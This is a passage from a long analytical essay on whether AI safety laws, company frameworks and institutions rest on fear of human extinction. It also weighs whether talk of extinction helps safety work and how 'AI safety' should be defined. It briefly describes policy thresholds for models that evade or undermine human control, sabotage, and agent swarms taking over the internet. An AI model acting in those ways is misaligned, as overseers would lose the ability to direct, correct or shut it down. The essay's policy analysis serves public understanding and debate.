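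The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can comply. Its stated overall aim is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety, fundamental rights and the environment. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has put online, lists four risks that every company following it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

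The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require that anyone die or that the loss be permanent. The official who rules out extinction would probably keep this risk too, since she wouldn't want a model that nobody can shut down to run a power grid. Companies also have to consider other possible risks, and the code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, privacy and the concentration of power. The code lists irreversible harm as only one of several features that can help make a risk systemic.

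The experts who led the drafting wrote in a statement published with the chapter that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They wanted the rules to apply to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. People who fear extinction expect the danger to appear there, but a regulator worried only about cyberattacks would also concentrate on the most capable models.

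### Sudden and gradual disasters

A threshold of more than 50 people has no upper limit, so a sudden extinction caused by an escaped model would meet California's definition. The law therefore covers some existential risks without naming them, but it covers others poorly. If companies and ministries gradually handed their decisions to AI systems, as in the earlier example, there might be no single incident, no deaths and no damaged property. California also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a federal government that lawfully used AI to make its own power permanent could fall outside the definition.

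The European code could handle such a case better, because its definition of loss of control doesn't require deaths and its examples include the concentration of power. But the code's test is whether people can control a particular model. Each ministry in the example could still shut down its own system on any given day, although the country could no longer manage if they all did so at once.

Legislators may have feared extinction even if their laws don't mention it. No one could enforce a penalty after an extinction, so a legislator who feared one would still have to regulate smaller events and early warnings. She would also need votes from colleagues who didn't share her fear. But if the same law can serve both groups, its supporters don't all have to accept that AI poses an existential risk.

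### What the companies say

AI companies were writing their own rules before these laws existed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. The policies set capability thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks and would need new safeguards, though the companies don't agree on what counts as severe.

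Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to stating the existential premise. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document. One of the policy's thresholds covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Another covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The official would want to rewrite the definition but could keep the weapons threshold.

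OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms far smaller than extinction. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, this is about 40 times California's threshold for deaths and injuries, but extinction would kill 4 million times as many people. The 2023 beta version included existential risk in its definition of "catastrophic risk", but the 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't mention it. The 2025 framework does warn that AI systems able to improve themselves could create risks to human control.

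OpenAI puts a risk on its list of closely tracked dangers only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria suit an engineered virus better than gradual disempowerment, which is hard to measure and might never kill thousands of people.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses "severe" risks and gives no figure for them. It sets a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out "the model significantly undermining human control". It also says unrestricted access to a model that can fully automate AI research could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against the superhuman systems that might follow. The company has to produce a safety case at the highest thresholds.

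| Document | Harm it counts | Minimum | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act | Death, serious injury or property damage in a single incident | More than 50 people or $1 billion | A model evading control is one of three causes |
| EU code | Large-scale harm from the most advanced models | No figure | One of four risks that companies must assess |
| OpenAI | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | A possible result of AI improving itself |
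| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm | No figure | Has its own threshold |
| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats | No figure | Threshold for sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe |

A company that names a larger danger doesn't necessarily make a firmer promise. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model reaches a "Critical" capability, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping its own models' risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world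 could become less safe.

Anthropic's argument about competitors makes more sense for a disaster that would harm everyone whichever company caused it than for an ordinary product defect. A car maker couldn't excuse faulty brakes by pointing to a competitor's. Attention to the largest risks therefore helped to justify a weaker individual commitment. The same argument would apply to an engineered pandemic that most people survived. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

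OpenAI's firmer promise may also change. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of Astra's abilities and the attack on Hugging Face, and neither reason depends on a prediction about extinction.

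### The *International AI Safety Report 2026*

In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the second *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned to summarise the science. It covers general-purpose AI and focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. It sorts these risks into malicious use (such as fraud and biological weapons), malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole (such as unemployment and loss of personal autonomy).

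The report lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability. It says experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it but were improving in relevant ways. A reader can therefore use the chapters on cyberattacks or jobs without any view on extinction. But the 2026 edition is narrower than the first, published in January 2025. It kept loss of control but dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, several of which usually belong to AI ethics.

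### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British government made a similar choice when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change.

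That seems to have been largely true of the technical research. The institute went on testing models and studying how to control them, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. It gave up bias, the subject furthest from extinction, whereas alignment research would have been an obvious thing to cut if the government had dropped the word "safety" to get away from existential risk.

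The United States went further in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would resist what the government considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American companies and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. It would still test companies' models under voluntary agreements, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

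The announcement's examples of demonstrable risks didn't include loss of control. But although the government had rejected the language of AI safety, the White House's AI Action Plan, published the next month, still called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, partly because the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

### What caused these institutions to exist

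Fear of extinction clearly helped to create the British institute. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in October 2023, he quoted the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety had published that May. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he also told people not to lose sleep over it. The evidence is weaker for the American institute, which the government set up after an executive order that covered issues ranging from weapons to civil rights. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had long worried about an AI takeover, but his appointment doesn't show why the government wanted the institute.

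The same concern helped shape the company policies. Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023. The organisation that became METR helped develop the idea while it was still part of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs, so even here people who feared extinction borrowed from an older tradition.

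GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The claim is plausible for the two state laws, which require companies to publish such frameworks, but less so for the EU Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 as a product-safety law for uses such as hiring and credit. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models and reached a deal only three months after Anthropic published its first policy. The frameworks had more time to influence the EU's 2025 code of practice. Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, was one of the chairs who led its drafting.

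SB 53 has mixed origins. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored and the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, SB 53 was an attempt to put the recommendations of a June 2025 report into law. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists among the bill's supporters several groups concerned that AI could "go rogue", a large trade union and a state oversight body. Without the groups concerned about rogue AI, the bill might have come later or not at all, but the legislature passed a law that the union and the oversight body could support for their own reasons.

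Most of these bodies can therefore operate without the existential premise, although some of them probably wouldn't exist in their present form if nobody had believed it. The vehicle standards don't state the premise and didn't result from it. The state laws and the European code don't state it either, but people who feared extinction influenced all of them, most visibly in the clauses on deception and loss of control. Of the documents compared here, only Anthropic's policy includes existential threats in its definition of the harm to prevent, but much of the practical work under that policy is on weapons, sabotage and security, and a government would want that work done anyway.

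## Does talk of extinction help or harm safety work?

Talk of extinction has clearly affected safety work, since people who feared extinction helped found safety institutes and shape company policies. Whether it has helped on balance is a separate question from whether the danger is real, because a true warning can drive away people who might have helped and an exaggerated one can raise money for useful research.

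Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as mainly about existential risk may keep some researchers away, mislead the public and make doubters resist safety measures. They call these "potential drawbacks", and their review of 383 papers couldn't test them because it covered published research, not who stayed away or what the public believed. Other critics add that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing.

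### Researchers who stay away

There is some evidence that the field is insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes. Their main complaints were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. The field also has few women, especially in technical roles, although a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Transformer suggests that women are scarce partly because the field often prioritizes alignment over jobs and other near-term problems. But computer science had few women before anyone worried about superintelligence, and effective altruists recruited much of the field's early talent through their own networks.

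The field has grown quickly despite talk of extinction, as the rise in conference papers since 2020 shows. Some researchers may do safety work but avoid calling it that, like Krueger's acquaintance in alignment. A funder could find out how many others stay away altogether by advertising the same fellowship in two ways, one mentioning extinction and the other mentioning failures in hospitals and software, and comparing the applicants.

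People who fear extinction also have a reason to care whether talk of it helps or harms safety work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that a more open field would bring fresh perspectives on existential risk. Researchers who all accept the same argument are less likely to find its mistakes.

### What the public believes

According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group in the Seismic poll, while job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high. But a poll about the dangers of AI doesn't measure what people think safety researchers do. Someone could worry mostly about jobs and still believe that "AI safety" means preventing human extinction.

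Some commentators treat AI safety and extinction risk as the same subject. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wrote that "AI safety hit the big time" in the week in September 2026 when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Many other people may have no picture of the field. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that the usual response outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?"

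### Does extinction distract from present harm?

The charge that talk of extinction is a distraction is older than ChatGPT. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that misguided fears about AI could divert resources. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, thought that stories about superintelligence were important but might distract people from pressing issues. *Nature*'s editors repeated the charge in their 2023 editorial, and the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors took it up in 2024. Price's reply to the editors gives a reason to pay attention to extinction, but it leaves open whether doing so makes people pay less attention to other problems.

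Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short lead texts about existential threats from AI, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ.

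Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of those harms.

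| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
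| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With 69 tests at the usual 5% level, about three would show an effect by chance alone.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one of them is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which came very close to the 5% level even after the adjustment. Readers of the existential headlines may have thought that bias or job losses would matter less by comparison. But the third study, which was larger, found a change of +0.11 with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a drop as large as 0.42 unlikely.

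In the third study, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

That is good evidence about how ordinary readers respond to a few headlines, but the critics were often worried about legislators, editors and foundations. Somebody filling in a survey can rate two dangers an 8 without choosing between them, but a legislature has limited time, and a foundation that gives its last million dollars to one group can't give it to another. The experiments also couldn't measure the effect of reading about extinction every week for a year. Even the control group had lived through the publicity of 2023, so some distraction could have happened before the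 experiments began.

The events of 2023 provide a rough check on whether talk of extinction drew money and policy away from current harms. After extinction became front-page news that spring, President Biden still issued an executive order that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. That was nearly four times as much a year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk.

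None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had made people more interested in nearly everything about AI, and foundations can take many months to change direction. The renamed British institute later dropped bias but kept alignment research. That gives the critics somewhat more support, though fear of extinction may have had little to do with the decision.

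### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he didn't say it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

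Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. By 14 September, Smith's screenshots showed 170 million views for Coxon's post and 42.4 million for Hubinger's. One person can account for many views, but few papers on robustness reach an audience that large.

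That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for companies to slow down. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

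Neither reason requires a belief in extinction. Losses of that size would be hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe. Coxon's post probably didn't prompt the essay either, since Amodei took his goal from the statement that AI company employees had signed in July, and Anthropic is unlikely to have arranged its new commitments in less than a week. The publicity may still have brought the essay more readers.

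Amodei's first step was to give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably.

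On 16 September, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on extinction risk from AI at the invitation of Bernie Sanders, and Hinton told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year to act. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained that nobody from cybersecurity was present. If so, a briefing about the largest danger left out people who deal with computer break-ins every day, a small example of the distraction that critics fear.

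In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing in general. A senator who worried only about cyberattacks could readily vote for the first three. She might need more persuading on the speed limit, though the internet-wide attack Amodei describes would be one argument for it.

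### Did the warnings create resistance?

The resignation quickly prompted hostile columns. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the situation worse. In the Semafor column *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Albergotti (2026) argued that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks, like economic or social upheaval. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) considered people in the industry less reliable than outsiders because they work in it.

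Several of these doubters wanted *safety measures*, though Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's third objection is that doubters will resist them. Marcus said that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Karpf thought that a few lightly regulated companies racing for money were likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he didn't trust Amodei to set the pace. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) even defended pacing as a way to speed up AI, arguing that slower development would be smoother and therefore faster in the end.

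People with the power to pass laws may have reacted differently from columnists. Marcus also reported a campaign, apparently from the right, to discredit Coxon personally, including an unsupported claim that he worked for the Democrats. People who already oppose regulation may find an extreme prediction easy to ridicule, but they often have other reasons to oppose it. The commerce secretary, for example, complained about censorship when he renamed the American institute.

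In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) himself blamed some of the people giving warnings for the backlash. He wrote that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thought made a backlash inevitable. If he is right, part of the resistance came from the style of the warnings, and calmer people could discuss the same danger with less resistance.

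In September he also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later systems. People who fear extinction may be tempted to ask for drastic measures as early as possible, but acting too early can use up public patience before the measures can do any good.

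### Suspicion of the companies

Some critics think AI companies gain from frightening people. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Critics variously suspect that executives want customers to conclude that such a dangerous product must be powerful, want newspapers to write less about plagiarism and water use, or want rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

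Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have lost him about $2 million in equity. Yann LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion and isn't worried. Amodei's proposal also resembles one he was promoting at OpenAI in 2017. He feared an arms race at the time and hired an adviser, who suggested a coalition of laboratories working with an international body. According to that adviser, OpenAI's president kept asking how the company would raise more money.

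This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. But sincere warnings can still be wrong, and they can also bring in money. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leader would often benefit if everyone agreed to go more slowly, which is a reason for someone else to design the rules, even if Amodei is sincere.

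The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026) that the field's founders wanted digital "posthumans" to spread through the universe, and saw superintelligence as the way to achieve this. On this account, Bostrom's concept of existential risk covers anything that would prevent such a future, including a decision never to build superintelligence. An "aligned" superintelligence would then be one that brought about the founders' utopia, which might have no place for people like us. Torres therefore calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist".

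Torres rightly notes that protecting "humanity's potential" may be a very different goal from keeping humans alive, and the public should know which goal people have when they ask for money. This ambiguity also helps explain why some people who feared superintelligence founded companies to build it. But the founders' hopes don't determine what later researchers want. When Hubinger says that AI could kill all humans, he means the people alive now, who have reason to object whatever they think of settling space. Torres also suspects that allies coordinated the publicity for Coxon's resignation. They may have, but campaigners coordinate publicity whether or not their claims are true.

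### Talent, money and attention

The best argument for talking about extinction is that it moves some people to make drastic changes to their careers. John Sherman had spent decades in television and video production and knew nothing about AI until 2023, when he read an article in which Yudkowsky said that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI. He now runs an organisation that explains the risk to the public. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he resigned. Someone would be unlikely to do that over a model that mislabels photographs, although people have resigned over weapons and surveillance.

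Fear of extinction motivated much of the field's early funding, including Musk's grants in 2015. But it also attracted talent and money to the companies that build AI. Transformer reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared this to an oil industry whose largest firms existed because of people worried about the climate, which would make an observer suspicious. Judging the overall effect on safety would therefore require counting both the safety researchers who came because of extinction and the engineers who came to build AI before somebody less careful did, and estimating how much those engineers sped up its development.

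Talk of extinction has attracted attention more reliably than it has led to action. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how a book with the same title became a bestseller, won praise from both Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and was seen in a congressman's hands during a session. Yet a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) had already concluded that messages about existential risk had not produced sustained public action. It found that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health, and it tested such messages on 1,063 respondents.

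Two of the paper's authors work for Seismic, which also produced the poll that ranked existential risk last, so the paper and the poll are not independent findings. Surveys also measure how concerned people are, not whether they will go to a meeting. Still, campaigners who fear extinction have begun to act on similar advice. Sherman wants to work with parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres, though his own main concern is extinction.

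The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a movement that takes up everyone's complaints may drop existential risk when it has to compromise, and that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't always make good policy. He would prefer to rely on experts' credibility and on the vague support for regulation that most people already have. His argument assumes that extinction deserves priority, so it depends partly on whether the risk is real, since someone who thinks the risk is negligible would see no loss in leaving it out.

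Frightening messages can also reach people who respond with violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. The activist group whose forum he had used condemned the attack. One case is little evidence of how often this might happen, and Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence one might expect. But the attack is still a reason for campaigners to offer frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

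### Strong safeguards without superintelligence

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a programme for people who take advanced AI seriously but doubt that superintelligence will simply overwhelm society. They sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether slow-moving institutions will limit how quickly it does. They say many AI executives answer yes to the first and neglect the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. Others recognise the institutional limits but want to keep existing institutions as they are.

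Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. They think researchers should ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. So far, though, they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

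Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on making each model safe. They treat alignment as one defence among several and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. A hospital that can treat patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used an aligned model, an altered one or none. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments could improve resilience without extraordinary powers over what companies release.

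A government could adopt most of this programme and pay for alignment research, outside evaluation and better defences without having any opinion about extinction. It could also support some of Amodei's pacing, since Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. But resilience helps only if people keep enough control to recover. How much a government should spend on prevention rather than resilience therefore depends on how likely a permanent loss of control is, regardless of how many people the warning persuades.

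## How should AI safety be defined?

A hospital that learns to treat patients during an AI-assisted cyberattack reduces the harm AI does, but few people would call its managers AI safety researchers. Whether that label fits depends on how AI safety is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most detailed case for a broad definition.

### Three conceptions

Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. This definition includes work on biased hiring software and leaks of private data as well as work on AI takeover.

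According to the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this view even in texts that seem to accept the broad one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, first listed accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

According to the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, so a project counts as AI safety work only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their probability. This excludes Bostrom's argument that machines with very different goals would all seek resources. It also excludes proposals to license developers who train very large models.

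The Safety Conception has limits too. It doesn't cover research on whether a government may legitimately let a machine make a decision, on justice for people AI has already harmed, or on new forms of political representation that AI might allow. Some researchers consider fairness a matter of justice rather than harm, so the definition excludes some of the AI ethics work it was intended to include.

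### Which concept would be best to have?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define "AI safety" using conceptual engineering, in which they ask what the concept is for and then look for the version that best serves that purpose, rather than asking what most people mean by the term. They set two purposes for the concept, which should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harm that AI causes.

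On the first purpose, they argue that a philosopher who studies whether machines would seek power and an engineer who detects unusual inputs are both trying to prevent harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception can't easily explain what the two have in common, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and applies to harms of any size. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. The Engineering Conception includes the engineer but not the philosopher.

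This part of the argument is convincing for the field today, but it may weaken as AI spreads. Electricians, burns surgeons and people who plan for power cuts all reduce harm from electricity, but people don't consider them one field. If AI becomes as common as electricity, a shared aim of reducing harm from AI may not be enough to unite researchers into one field either.

On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI, and experts by how much they know about reducing it. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers every harm but uses only engineering methods and consults only engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm.

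That result is close to being true by construction. If *S* is the set of all projects, *C* is any smaller set within it, and *V*(*x*) is the expected harm that project *x* prevents, then

max *V*(*x*) over *S* ≥ max *V*(*x*) over *C*.

Having more options can't make the best one worse. The same reasoning would count against a community that funded only left-handed researchers, so it isn't specific to catastrophe.

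The inequality also assumes that the communities have equal resources and judge projects equally well. Suppose the broad community has $100 million and saves 10 lives per million dollars, while the catastrophic one saves 9 per million but attracts $150 million because its subject frightens donors. The broad community then saves 1,000 lives and the catastrophic one saves 1,350. The broad community might instead attract more money, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect. The thought experiment leaves out a definition's effect on donors, which is an empirical question.

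Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give reasons that don't depend on the construction. They imagine two papers that report similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one paper presents its results as a lesson about future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that paper clearly counts as AI safety, although the other contributes just as much. Researchers who add such a lesson will mostly be those who already accept the conception, so the conception works as a test of belief. A journal could measure this effect by sending reviewers the same paper with two different introductions.

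They add that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. That is a good reason not to exclude it, but it could also mislead a broad community. A committee that tries to rank projects by expected harm reduction may end up ranking them by how easily it can measure the reduction. Research on systems that nobody has built would then rank lower, even if it should be expected to reduce harm more.

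### Priority by merit

Some readers will worry that a broadly defined field would neglect catastrophic risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on this risk would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, but it wouldn't be "prioritized *automatically*". They suspect that it would not have more merit than other work, though they give no estimates.

The ranking is very sensitive to those estimates. Suppose that $10 million spent on improving a diagnostic model would prevent 1,000 deaths, and that the same money spent on alignment would reduce the chance of extinction by *r*. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the alignment project saves more lives on average if

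*r* > 1,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 8 million.

An expert who thinks the project reduces the risk by 1 in a million will expect it to save 8,000 lives, while one who thinks the reduction is 1 in 100 million will expect it to save 80. No experiment could settle who is right, and both can accept the Safety Conception.

The broad definition of AI safety leaves open how much existential risk matters, but it has the advantage of requiring someone to compare that risk with other harms and defend the comparison. People who think existential risk is the largest harm should be able to accept this, though they would have more reason to resist if they expected the committee to ignore any estimate it couldn't verify.

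### How the meaning of "safety" has spread

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, University of York safety researchers Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from an older definition used in safety science, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They chose this definition partly because industrial standards already use it, including the main standard for electronic safety systems.

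They then apply an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts of harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. People later applied the word to milder acts, such as a single incident, and to new kinds of behaviour, such as abuse online or between adults at work. Haslam calls the first change vertical creep and the second horizontal creep.

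Fearnley and Habli find that the word "safety" has spread in both directions in AI. It has spread downwards to milder harms, such as low mood and dependence on chatbots, whereas engineers had mostly considered injury, death and severe psychological damage. It has also spread sideways to other kinds of harm, such as social injustice and existential risk. The British government's discussion paper for its 2023 summit, for example, listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms to assess. Fearnley and Habli think the technology is the main cause, since older machines could not flatter a lonely person or influence millions of voters.

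On this account, existential risk and social injustice are both later additions to the meaning of "safety", so neither the people focused on existential risk nor those focused on social injustice can accuse the other group of stretching a word that was originally their own. This is consistent with the evidence that people worried about superintelligence were early users of the phrase "AI safety", because they could have given "safety" a meaning that most engineers would not have recognised.

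But extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, because an AI system that kills everyone harms human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. Their argument therefore applies much better to lasting disempowerment, which might injure nobody, than to extinction.

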